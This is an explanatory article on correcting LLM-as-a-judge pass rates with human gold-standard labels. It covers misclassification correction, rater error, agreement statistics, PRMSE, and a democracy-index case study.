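# Calibrating automated graders against human gold-standard labels

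## What calibration does and the three assumptions it rests on

An automated grader is a program that scores an AI system's outputs without a human reading them. Most graders today are large language models that follow a written rubric. Given a question and an answer, the grader returns a pass or a fail, a mark on a scale, or a choice between two answers. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and use it because there is too much output for people to read. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, point out that many studies now use language models to write both the questions and the answers in bulk, so people cannot review every pair.

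Evaluators usually want to know how people would have judged the outputs, but a grader's pass rate measures only how the grader judged them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the extreme case of a grader that passes everything and so yields a score of 100% however bad the answers are. Real graders do better, but they wrongly pass some outputs and wrongly fail others, and these errors rarely cancel out. Even so, evaluators commonly report the raw pass rate without a correction or confidence interval, a habit that Fiedler (2026) criticises in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

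Calibration is the usual remedy for errors in an automated grader's scores. People assign gold-standard labels, which are trusted human judgments, to a small sample of outputs called the calibration set. The grader scores the same sample, and the evaluator works out how the scores relate to the labels. The evaluator then applies that relation to the deployment set, the large collection of outputs that have only grader scores and about which the evaluator wants to make a claim. The true pass rate is the share of the deployment set that would deserve a pass if someone judged every output without error.

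Chen and colleagues explain that neither the human labels nor the grader verdicts are enough alone. Two hundred human labels give a pass rate near 50% a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Ten thousand grader verdicts reduce the margin to one point, but the estimate is centered on the wrong pass rate.

### From the true pass rate to the grader's pass rate

Two numbers describe the errors of a grader that returns only pass or fail. Sensitivity is the share of truly good outputs that the grader passes. Specificity is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. An evaluator uses the calibration set to estimate sensitivity as the share of human-passed outputs that the grader also passed, and specificity as the share of human-failed outputs that it also failed.

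The grader's pass rate follows from these. Let t stand for the true pass rate. Good outputs make up a share t of the deployment set, and the grader passes a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Bad outputs make up the remaining 1 − t, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives

grader's pass rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

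and collecting the terms that contain t gives

grader's pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity).

The bracket in front of t has a name, Youden's J, after a 1950 paper by Youden, though Fiedler traces the index back to Peirce in 1884. So:

**grader's pass rate = J × true pass rate + (1 − specificity)**

This is a straight line with slope J. It starts at 1 − specificity, where no output is good and every pass is a mistake. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader with a J of 0 gives a flat line, so its pass rate is the same for excellent outputs as for terrible ones.

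Take 10,000 outputs, half of them good, and a grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. (Lee and colleagues use the same grader in their simulations.)

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Truly bad | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

J is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.60. The grader passes 60% of a set in which 50% deserve to pass.

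The grader reaches the correct verdict on 8,000 of the 10,000 outputs, but its pass rate is ten points too high because it wrongly passes 1,500 outputs and wrongly fails only 500. If the two error rates were swapped, so that sensitivity was 0.7 and specificity 0.9, the grader would still be right 80% of the time, but it would pass only 40% of outputs, which is ten points too low. The agreement rate alone therefore does not determine whether a pass rate is too high or too low, or by how much.

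Grading more outputs does not correct the error either. The true figure is 50%, but the usual 95% confidence interval around the grader's figure runs from about 59% to 61% with 10,000 verdicts, and from 59.9% to 60.1% with a million. An error like this, which pushes the result in one direction and does not shrink with more grading, is called a systematic bias.

An evaluator also cannot measure the bias once and subtract ten points from every later result, because the bias changes with the true pass rate. Lee and colleagues show that this grader overstates true pass rates below 75% and understates those above. It gives 42% for a set with a true pass rate of 20%, and 84% for one with a true rate of 90%. The grader also shrinks differences between pass rates, which statisticians call attenuation, because J multiplies every difference. If a new version of a model improves from 50% to 60%, the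 grader's figure rises from 60% to 66%. The misclassification correction runs the formula backwards, from the grader's 60% to the true 50%.

A J of 0.6 is fairly high by the standard of Fiedler's measurements. Fiedler had two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade two smaller models' answers to mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. The J values ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 on one model's mathematics answers but 0.18 on the same model's biology answers. A grader's J therefore means little without naming the outputs it was measured on.

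The formula also applies to graders that choose between two answers. In that case, "good" means that human readers prefer answer A, and the true pass rate is how often they prefer A.

Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago. A screening test misclassifies some people, so the share who test positive is not the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), called the share of positives "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is and gave a correction. Medical researchers have since applied similar corrections to COVID-19 and to causes of death. The practice of learning from a sample of human marks comes from automated essay scoring. In the 1960s, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade predicted teachers' marks from features a computer could count, such as essay length. Researchers who classify text do much the same. Lauderdale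 (2022), in *Pragmatic Social Measurement*, describes projects in which people code a sample of documents for something like populist argument, and a model then predicts those codes from the documents' words.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

In machine learning the word more often refers to something else, and the two are easy to mix up.

So far, "calibration" has meant what an instrument maker does. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it in two steps. The first establishes a relation between the values a standard provides and an instrument's readings, and the second uses that relation to turn new readings into results. Lauderdale gives the example of a plastic ruler, whose marks give lengths in centimetres only because somebody matched them to a better standard. In grading, the human labels are the standard and the grader's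 score is the reading.

The other sense concerns stated confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A grader can meet this condition perfectly and still produce a useless pass rate. Suppose it assigns each of 10,000 outputs a 60% chance of being good, and 6,000 of them are good. If the program passes every output with a chance above 50%, it passes all 10,000.

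The two are connected, because averaging the probabilities in that example, instead of counting passes, gives the right answer of 60%. This works only as long as the confidence stays matched on the outputs in question, and a check on one set of outputs does not guarantee that for another. Žliobaitė (2026) argues more broadly in *What Do Learned Models Measure?* that models with well-matched confidence can differ systematically on the quantity they are supposed to measure, particularly after retraining or a change in the data. For example, two thermometers whose readings come from trained models could each pass the standard tests of prediction and still disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature.

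### The three assumptions

Lauderdale sets out three conditions for any measure built by fitting easily obtained indicators to a small set of gold-standard values. He is writing about social science, but the conditions apply unchanged to graders. Each requires some discrepancy to be small and unrelated to whatever the measure will be used to compare. Large random errors make individual scores unreliable and can make real differences look smaller. Errors related to the comparison do more damage. A grader that favors long answers may do little harm on a uniform set of outputs, but it will mislead anyone who uses it to compare a wordy model with a terse one.

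The *training-set assumption* is that the human labels measure the intended quality without systematic error. For example, the intended quality might be whether medical advice is safe, while the label records only what an annotator decided after reading it for a minute. If the assumption fails, the calibration reproduces the labellers' mistake across the whole deployment set, and nothing in the fit reveals it. In the running example, labellers who pass one bad output in ten would lead a flawless calibration to estimate 55% instead of 50%. As Lauderdale puts it, the labels are the new measure's only connection to the concept, so the measure can be no better than the labels.

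The *representativeness assumption* is that the relation between grader score and human label is the same in the calibration set and the deployment set. Suppose people labelled last year's outputs, but this year's bad answers are more persuasive, so specificity has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6. The grader now passes 65% of outputs, and an evaluator who corrects with last year's numbers estimates that 58% are good, when the true figure is still 50%. Lauderdale's ideal is a large enough random sample from the population the evaluator wants to measure, though he concedes that most projects have to make do with less.

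The relation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels can be measured in two directions. Sensitivity and specificity start from the human label and give the chance of each verdict. The other direction starts from the verdict and gives the chance that the output is good. In the example, 4,500 of the 6,000 outputs the grader passed are good, or 75%. This percentage depends on the true pass rate, so it can change even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a deployment set with a true pass rate of 20%, the same grader would pass 4,200 outputs out of 10,000, and only 1,800 of those, or 43%, would be good. Lee and colleagues show that different correction methods need different directions of the relation to stay fixed, so an evaluator has to know which direction a method relies on before deciding whether a calibration set is representative enough.

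The *indicator assumption* is that the grader's scores, together with any other inputs to the calibration, carry enough information about the human label. A grader with sensitivity 0.3 and specificity 0.7 fails this assumption completely. It has a J of zero and passes 30% of any set, regardless of how many items humans would pass, so calibration can't recover the human pass rate from its scores. Failures are usually partial. For example, a grader that receives a summary without the original document can judge the prose but has little information about accuracy, and a more sophisticated statistical model can't supply what is missing. Lauderdale advises that better indicators are generally worth more than fancier models, and that any aspect of the concept missing from the indicators will also be missing from the measure.

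Work on stated confidence raises the same three concerns. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method for reducing systematic biases in language-model grading and warns that the method inherits the limitations of its human preference labels. The method may also fail for groups that are absent from the calibration data or whose pattern of errors cannot be recovered from the chosen inputs.

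An evaluator can test the indicator assumption on the calibration set by checking how well the scores predict labels held out from the fitting. Testing representativeness requires human labels from the deployment set, which an evaluator usually lacks. The training-set assumption is even harder to test, because checking the labels requires better judgments to compare them with.

### Expert scores of democracy

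In one case from political science, the deployment set does have human labels. Several organisations publish yearly scores of how democratic each country is, based partly on expert judgment. The average scores have drifted down in recent years. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suggested that some of the decline might have occurred because the experts had heard so much about democratic backsliding that they had become more inclined to see it.

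Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues examined that suspicion with what amounts to a calibration in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024). They trained a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) to predict expert scores from before 2000, when talk of backsliding had not yet caught on. The forest used 26 indicators that require little judgment, including the vote and seat shares of the largest parties, whether power changed hands, and how much of the population could vote. They then applied it to 2000–2022 and compared its predictions with the experts' actual scores. They did this separately for three indices: Polity2, Freedom House, and the Varieties of Democracy project's Polyarchy index. The training years began in 1900, or in 1972 for Freedom House, which did not exist earlier.

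In grading terms, the expert scores are the human labels and the 26 indicators stand in for the grader's scores. The years before 2000 are the calibration set and the years from 2000 on are the deployment set. The table gives averages over 167 countries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Year | Polity2: recorded | Polity2: predicted | Polyarchy: recorded | Polyarchy: predicted | Freedom House: recorded | Freedom House: predicted |
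|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
| 2005 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2010 | 0.692 | 0.686 | 0.526 | 0.528 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| 2018 | 0.705 | 0.705 | 0.521 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| 2022 | none | 0.688 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

For Polity2, whose data end in 2018, the predicted and recorded averages differ by at most 0.015 in every year from 2001. For Polyarchy, they stay close until the mid-2010s, and the gap reaches 0.048 at the end of the series. The gap is largest for Freedom House, whose recorded average falls from 2006 onwards while the predicted average keeps rising until 2017. By 2022, the forest predicts 0.641, while the experts recorded 0.526.

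The 2018 row shows why the training-set assumption matters. The countries and the 26 indicators are the same, yet the predicted level of democracy is 0.705, 0.550 or 0.651 depending on whose scores the forest was trained on. The forest provides no way to tell which scores are right. Weitzel and colleagues assume only that the scores before 2000 are free of bias from later talk of backsliding. Older biases may well remain, but they are tolerable in a study of trends as long as they stay constant.

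Weitzel and colleagues attribute the gap for Freedom House mainly to a failure of representativeness. Around its 2006 edition, the organisation reworded several survey questions and its coding guidelines, increased its analysts from 14 to 23, and began to publish subcategory scores. A given score may therefore no longer have corresponded to the same facts. An earlier period offers some support for this explanation. A forest trained on Freedom House scores from before 1988 also goes wrong in the early 1990s, about the time that Raymond Gastil, for many years the index's only coder, left the project. Weitzel and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on decades of rising democracy could predict a fall. They trained it on earlier periods of growth, and it predicted the declines of the interwar years and the 1970s well for the two indices that reach back that far.

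The gap could also come from a failure of the indicator assumption, because none of the 26 indicators measures press freedom directly. If governments put more pressure on newspapers after 2005 but left elections alone, experts could see the change, but the forest's predictions would not reflect it. Weitzel and colleagues answer that serious pressure on the press should affect the ruling party's vote share, and that if it does not, the pressure may not have mattered much. This is the least convincing step in their argument, since Freedom House counts civil liberties as well as political rights, and election returns are an odd way to detect harassment of editors. The timing is better evidence for their view. The gap starts to widen around the 2006 edition, while the other two indices show no global downturn until the following decade. But a change in coding and the lack of a direct press freedom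 indicator could both contribute to the gap, and the averages alone cannot show how much is due to each.

Weitzel and colleagues write that their approach "does not assess validity; rather, it assesses consistency through time", so a close match would not show that the scores are valid. Freedom House may have become a better measure of democracy after 2005, but comparing its scores with the predictions of a forest trained only on the earlier scores could not distinguish that improvement from error.

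## Producing the human labels, and what their errors do

If the calibration set is representative, correcting a grader's pass rate recovers the pass rate that the human labellers would have produced if they had read the whole deployment set. That figure is a sound estimate of the true pass rate only if the labels are free of systematic error. This condition is the training-set assumption, where the "training set" is the human-labelled outputs used to learn the calibration. Neither a better grader nor a larger calibration set corrects systematic error in the labels, so evaluators have to address it earlier, when they decide what people will judge and how.

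### Choosing the quality and the raters

Evaluators first decide which quality the label records. The question "Is this answer good?" mixes accuracy with tone and completeness, so two careful raters can reach opposite verdicts while agreeing on every fact. Such disagreement is less likely with a narrower question, such as "Does this summary contain a claim that the article does not support?", though borderline cases remain. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) attributes these cases to ambiguity and vagueness. A case is ambiguous when the rater lacks context, such as the conversation around a rude-sounding remark. It is vague when the definition is incomplete and does not settle, for example, whether sarcasm counts as toxic. Evaluators can reduce ambiguity by showing raters the surrounding text, and vagueness by writing a fuller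 definition. The grader needs the same text and definition so that it answers the same question as the raters.

Essay-scoring researchers use classical test theory, in which every output has a "true score". Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes this as the average score that a population of raters would give. The true score therefore depends on which population is chosen. If lay readers judge medical advice, the true score is average lay opinion, and an answer with a dangerous dose scores high if most lay readers overlook the dose. Hiring more lay readers only brings the labels closer to average lay opinion.

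Several non-experts can still provide better training labels than one expert. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) cite a 2008 experiment by Snow and colleagues, in which a system trained on labels from several non-experts did better on average than one trained on a single expert's labels. Pooling labels helps when each person makes different errors, because those errors tend to cancel, but it can't supply knowledge that everyone in the pool lacks.

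### How many raters, and what they may see

Raters have a sensitivity and a specificity, just as graders do. In the running example, half of the 10,000 outputs are good. If raters pass 95% of the good outputs and fail 90% of the bad ones, then with one rater per output they would pass 4,750 good outputs and 500 bad ones, or 52.5% of the set.

With three raters and a majority vote, the figure falls to 51.0% if the raters' errors are independent. The majority passes 99.3% of the good outputs and 2.8% of the bad ones. The third vote matters only when the first two raters disagree, which would happen on about 14% of outputs. Using a third rater only for those outputs gives the same verdicts with an average of 2.14 labels per output instead of 3. The evaluator could also use the extra labels to cover more outputs, and whether that is better depends on the sample design.

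Raters should give their verdicts before they see the grader's, which could influence them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks, with or without labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make workers faster, but they did make them more confident. Workers adopted many of the suggestions, and the distribution of labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers scored models against the assisted labels instead of unassisted ones, F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

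Suppose the raters in the running example would make no mistakes on their own, but accept the grader's verdict on a fifth of the outputs it gets wrong. They would then pass 300 bad outputs and fail 100 good ones. The grader's agreement with them would rise from 80% to 84%, and the corrected pass rate would move from 50% to 52%. If they always accepted the grader's verdict, agreement would reach 100% and the "corrected" pass rate would be the grader's raw 60%. Many organisations already have staff who review and approve a grader's verdicts, but those approvals are unsuitable as a calibration set because they can carry the same bias.

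Evaluators can settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion, or by sending the output to a more expert adjudicator. Discussion helps catch misreadings, but it also makes the raters' answers depend on each other. The evaluator should therefore record the separate verdicts first, since several of the corrections below need them. An adjudicator normally sees only the outputs on which raters disagreed, so if both raters made the same mistake, the output never reaches the adjudicator.

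### What agreement measures can and cannot show

Evaluators usually vouch for their labels by reporting how often raters agree. The plain percentage is hard to interpret, because people who give most outputs the same mark will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For marks on a scale, essay-scoring researchers prefer quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

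The adjustment makes kappa depend heavily on the spread of marks. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the distribution of human marks in SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries. For consistency with the article, 89% were fives out of five. Two raters who drew marks at random from that distribution would agree about 80% of the time. For coherence, where people used the whole scale, they would agree about 25% of the time. So if two raters agreed on 85% of summaries in each case, kappa would be about 0.26 for consistency and 0.80 for coherence. The low figure need not mean that the raters were careless, because there were few poor summaries to test them on. A grader that gave every summary a five would match 89% of the human marks for consistency but have a kappa of zero.

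High agreement does not show that the raters are right, either. Two raters who have the error rates above and make their errors independently agree on 86% of the outputs, with a kappa of 0.72. Labels from either of them put the pass rate 2.5 points too high. Two raters who never fail a good output but both pass the same 10% of bad ones agree every time, with a kappa of 1. Yet their labels put the pass rate 5 points too high, so choosing the pair with higher agreement would double the error in the pass rate.

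Agreement between grader and humans is just as hard to compare across studies, because it depends on how noisy the human labels are. Loukina and colleagues at the testing company ETS showed this with simulated data. They generated 10,000 responses with known true scores, then added random errors to create 200 raters and 25 scoring systems. They then compared one good system's scores with the average of two raters. The same system scores had a correlation of 0.69 with raters from a group that agreed poorly with each other and 0.86 with raters from a group that agreed well.

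A common fix is to measure how far a system's agreement with human raters falls below the raters' agreement with each other. This did not work well in the simulation, where it ranked some nearly perfect systems below mediocre ones when different systems were evaluated against raters of different quality.

A grader can agree with the human labels more closely than human raters agree with each other, though people often treat human–human agreement as a ceiling. Uto derives the ceiling from reliability, the share of the variation in the labels that comes from real differences between outputs and not from rater error. A grader that predicted every true score exactly would have a correlation with the labels equal to the square root of their reliability. In one of Uto's simulations, two very noisy raters had a weighted kappa of 0.48 with each other, while the true scores reached 0.80 against the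 raters' average. A grader that scored 0.60 would beat human agreement but still fall well short of the best attainable result. The gap narrows as raters become more accurate, and with fairly careful raters the two figures were 0.90 and 0.96.

### One settled label or several defensible ones

There are good reasons to settle on a single label per output. Sensitivity and specificity require a reference that sorts every output into good or bad. Many qualities also have a right answer. Whether a summary gets a date wrong does not depend on the reader's outlook, so if two raters differ, one of them has probably made a mistake. Uto lists fatigue, misunderstanding and carelessness as causes, and keeping the resulting errors in the data has no benefit. Somebody also has to act on the verdict, since a content filter either blocks a comment or lets it through.

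Guerdan and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for qualities such as toxicity or helpfulness. Even a single rater may consider two ratings reasonable, depending on how they read the instructions. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. They contrast forced-choice ratings, in which the rater must choose one option, with "response sets", in which the rater ticks every option that could reasonably apply.

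Forcing raters to choose one answer discards information. Suppose that 35 of 100 raters consider a comment toxic, 35 consider it not toxic, and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If two-thirds of the undecided raters choose "toxic", that answer gets 55 votes and becomes the gold label. Suppose also that a language model, asked 100 times, has the same mix of views but answers "not toxic" in two-thirds of its undecided cases. "Toxic" then gets only 45 votes, so the model's majority verdict is "not toxic". An evaluator would record an error even though the model's views match the raters'. The verdicts can also match when the views differ. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes determine the response sets only if the instructions specify what raters should do when several answers seem right. Without such a rule, infinitely many mixtures of views fit the same votes.

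To find out how much this matters, Guerdan and colleagues built 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering qualities such as factual consistency, fluency and toxicity, and tested nine commercial language models as graders. The models answered in both formats, several times per item, so the researchers could estimate how each one resolved its undecided cases. On fluency, the chance that a model that picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53.

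The researchers then imitated an organisation choosing a grader. They picked the model that scored best on a standard agreement measure and compared it with the model that was best at a practical job, either making the same block-or-allow decisions as people or estimating what share of outputs had a given property. Graders selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked first with response sets but second to last with forced choice. In the fluency task, selecting by one forced-choice measure led to a model whose estimate of the share of fluent outputs was off by an extra 28 percentage points. But selecting by Cohen's kappa led to the right model in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

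The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the researchers had to assume how often human raters were undecided. They tried a range of values taken from the language models. The experiments therefore show how badly selection can go if people are undecided as often as models are. They don't show how often people are actually undecided, which is an important gap in the evidence. The researchers recommend collecting both forced-choice ratings and response sets from people on a small subset of items, which would help to fill that gap. In their experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item.

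A pass rate depends on which outputs count as passes. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 outputs deserve a pass on any reasonable reading of the rubric and another 2,000 on some readings only. The true pass rate is 40% under a strict rule and 60% under a lenient one. If raters must choose between pass and fail, the measured rate falls somewhere between the two, depending on their habits. Guerdan and colleagues want the person who will use the result to decide how ambiguous outputs count. Their first recommendation is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option wherever possible. Each rater then still gives one answer, and the user decides what to do with the maybes. This keeps most of the advantages of a single label and seems the better default for any quality that needs interpretation, though it adds little for dates and doses.

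### Independent errors

The remaining calculations assume that the rule is settled and that every output really is either good or bad. The true pass rate is 50%, and the grader passes 60% of outputs.

Start with the raters described earlier, who have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and whose slips have nothing to do with the grader's. If they labelled all 10,000 outputs, the evaluator would see this:

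| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 4,425 | 825 | 5,250 |
| Human fails | 1,575 | 3,175 | 4,750 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The grader's apparent sensitivity is 4,425 / 5,250, or about 0.84, and its apparent specificity is 3,175 / 4,750, or about 0.67. Both are too low because when a rater mislabels an item that the grader got right, the evaluator counts the disagreement as the grader's error. Youden's J appears to be 0.51, but its true value is 0.60.

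Inverting the pass-rate formula with these figures gives 52.5%, the raters' own pass rate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) give the general size of the error as the share of all outputs that are bad but that raters pass, minus the share that are good but that raters fail. Here that is 5% minus 2.5%, or 2.5 percentage points. With these raters, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out at a true pass rate of about 67%, and above that the estimate would be too low.

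Independent errors also shrink the measured gap between models. Suppose a second model has a true pass rate of 60%. The raters would pass 61% of its outputs, so the true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the raters' own J, which is 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

That result requires a separate calibration set for each model. If the evaluator reuses the apparent sensitivity and specificity from the first model, the second model's estimate is 64.2% and the gap grows to 11.7 points. This happens because label errors make the apparent sensitivity and specificity depend on the true pass rate, even though the grader's real sensitivity and specificity do not. At a true pass rate of 60%, the apparent values would be 0.86 and 0.65. Random errors by raters can therefore shrink or exaggerate a difference, depending on how the evaluator calibrates.

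### Shared errors

Now suppose that the raters recognise every good output but wrongly pass 10% of the bad ones, and that the grader passes those too. These would probably be fluent answers with a factual mistake in the middle. The raters pass 5,500 outputs, 500 of them bad. The grader wrongly passes 1,500 outputs, but the evaluator counts 500 of those passes as correct because the raters passed the same outputs.

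| | Perfect labels | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pass rate | 50% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Apparent specificity | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Apparent J | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Grader–human agreement | 80% | 76% | 85% |
| Corrected estimate | 50% | 52.5% | 55% |

The corrected estimate would have been 55% even if the grader had not wrongly passed the same outputs as the raters, since the correction always gives the raters' own pass rate. But the shared error makes the grader look better, because it raises agreement to 85%. Agreement would have dropped to 78% if the raters had made the same number of mistakes independently of the grader. An evaluator who selects graders by agreement with these raters will therefore favour graders that make the same mistakes.

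Nothing in the calibration set reveals the problem. The raters may agree with each other perfectly, and testing the calibration on held-out labels would not help, because those labels contain the same mistakes. Even an expert review can miss the problem. People often send experts the cases where grader and human disagree, because they expect mistakes to be most likely there. In this example, the human is right in all 1,500 such cases, so the experts would report that the labels are flawless.

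### Standards that drift

Raters can also change their standards as they work. For example, they might fail every bad output in the first half of a project, then pass a fifth of them after seeing hundreds of poor answers. If the outputs arrive in random order, raters pass the same 10% of bad outputs overall as before, and a true pass rate of 50% is estimated as 55%. The error is worse if raters finish one model's outputs before starting on another's, because it all falls on the second model. Two models with true pass rates of 50% would receive 50% and 60%, and the second would seem ten points better. Randomizing the order prevents this false difference at no extra cost.

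Raters who discuss hard cases together may drift together, so agreement measured only once may not reveal drift. Barrett and Sherman (2025), in *Improving ML Training Data with Gold-Standard Quality Metrics*, recommend measuring agreement over several rounds of labelling and treating a decline in the variance of agreement as a sign that quality is improving. They also found that a burn-in period, in which raters practise before labelling starts, may not be enough to minimise errors.

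Another check is to slip earlier outputs back into the queue. In the drift example, if the raters see 100 outputs from the first half again near the end, they will change about ten verdicts, all from fail to pass. The raters with independent errors would change about 14 in 100, equally in both directions. A mostly one-way pattern therefore suggests drift rather than the ordinary noise that produces balanced changes.

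### Expert re-labelling and known error rates

The most direct remedy is to have experts relabel a subsample blind. The subsample should be random so that it includes outputs on which everyone already agrees. In the shared-error example, 100 random outputs would contain about five that the raters and the grader both wrongly passed. The evaluator can then treat the expert verdicts as the gold-standard labels and the ordinary raters as a second, better grader, which removes the need to model the raters' errors. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the expert verdicts to estimate the raters' error rates and correct for them.

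Choi and colleagues work out the second option. The raters' pass rate follows the same straight line as a grader's, so the evaluator can invert it in the same way:

true pass rate = (human pass rate − human false-pass rate) / human J

In the independent-error example, this is (0.525 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.50. The formula also works for the shared errors, where (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.50.

In practice the error rates must themselves be estimated, so the correction requires many expert labels. Suppose experts re-label 100 good and 100 bad outputs to measure the raters in the independent-error example. By the approximation that Choi and colleagues give, the uncertainty in the two error rates alone adds a 95% margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points to the corrected pass rate. That is more than the 2.5-point error the correction was meant to remove, and collecting more ordinary labels will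 not reduce it. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take nearly 600 expert verdicts. For raters this good, the correction is hardly worth making on a small budget, and the expert verdicts are more useful as a check for large errors.

The correction also depends on the raters' error rates staying the same across outputs. If raters pass 20% of a more persuasive model's bad outputs, but the evaluator corrects with the earlier rate of 10%, the evaluator will estimate a true pass rate of 50% as 56%.

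To correct the grader's sensitivity and specificity for human error, Choi and colleagues must also assume that the grader's errors and the human's are independent once the true quality is fixed. If an evaluator assumes this in the shared-error example, the grader's sensitivity appears to be 0.98 and its specificity 0.78, when the real values are 0.90 and 0.70. The estimated pass rate for the original set is still 50%, because the two overestimates cancel. But on a set with a true pass rate of 20%, the same figures give an estimate of 26%.

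These corrections generally require expert verdicts or repeated labels. As Choi and colleagues point out, a single noisy label per output does not determine the true pass rate. If human raters pass 52.5% of outputs, the true rate could be 52.5% with perfect raters, 50% with the raters in the example, or 58% with strict raters who fail a tenth of the good outputs.

### Adjusting for reliability

Essay-scoring researchers have a way to judge a grader that allows for rater noise and needs only a second rater on some of the outputs. Its name is proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the definition:

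PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between grader score and true score) / (variance of the true scores)

PRMSE is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than giving every output the average mark.

Two independent raters are enough to estimate both parts of the fraction, even though nobody can observe the true scores. If the raters' errors are random, half of the average squared difference between them equals the error variance of one rater. Suppose that error variance is 0.5, the variance of one rater's scores is 1.5, and the average squared difference between grader and rater is 0.75. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the last two figures leaves 1.0 for the variance of the true scores and 0.25 for the grader's own squared error, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.25/1.0, or 0.75. Without the adjustment, the result is 1 − 0.75/1.5, or 0.50. If the raters were more careful and their error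 variance were 0.1, the unadjusted figure for the same grader would rise to 0.68, while PRMSE would still be 0.75. PRMSE can therefore be used to compare graders tested on labels of different quality.

PRMSE measures how well a grader tracks the true scores, but it does not correct a pass rate. It assumes that rater errors are random, and Loukina and colleagues limit their analysis to scoring programmes organised to keep individual bias small. Shared errors inflate it. If a fifth of the raters' error variance in the example came from a mistake they shared with each other and with the grader, PRMSE would be 0.86 instead of 0.75, assuming the grader's total error stayed the same. PRMSE has no agreed pass mark, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, an ETS study. One natural comparison is with a second human rater, whose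 PRMSE would be 0.50 in the example.

### Doing without gold-standard labels

Researchers can estimate error rates even without trusted labels if each output has at least three imperfect ones. Egami and Shin (2026) develop this idea in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, for social scientists who use language models to code texts. The labels can come from people or from different models, and each source may have its own error rates.

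Three labels are the minimum because fewer would leave more unknowns than independent facts. Three pass/fail labels produce eight possible patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the true pass rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the labels' errors are independent once the true quality is fixed, and every label carries some information, the seven shares determine the seven unknowns. The only other assumption needed is that one of the labels is better than chance, since otherwise the data would fit equally well with "good" and "bad" swapped.

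Independence is a strong assumption, because some texts are hard for everyone and language models with similar training make similar mistakes. Egami and Shin therefore allow errors to be related through anything the researcher can measure and include in the statistical model, such as a text's length, its difficulty or a numerical summary of its content. They also suggest choosing labels that are likely to be wrong in different ways, for example labels from different families of language models. Human labels can be useful even if they are less accurate than the models', as long as the people have not seen the other labels.

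Their simulation imitated a study of how tone differs between Facebook and television in 12,973 political advertisements. The simulated errors met the independence condition by construction. A majority vote among the three best labels gave badly biased estimates, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1.8% of runs. With 15 labels, coverage was still only 54%. The new method achieved about 95% coverage with either 3 or 15 labels. A majority vote reduces errors on individual texts, but the remaining errors are not random with respect to the comparison.

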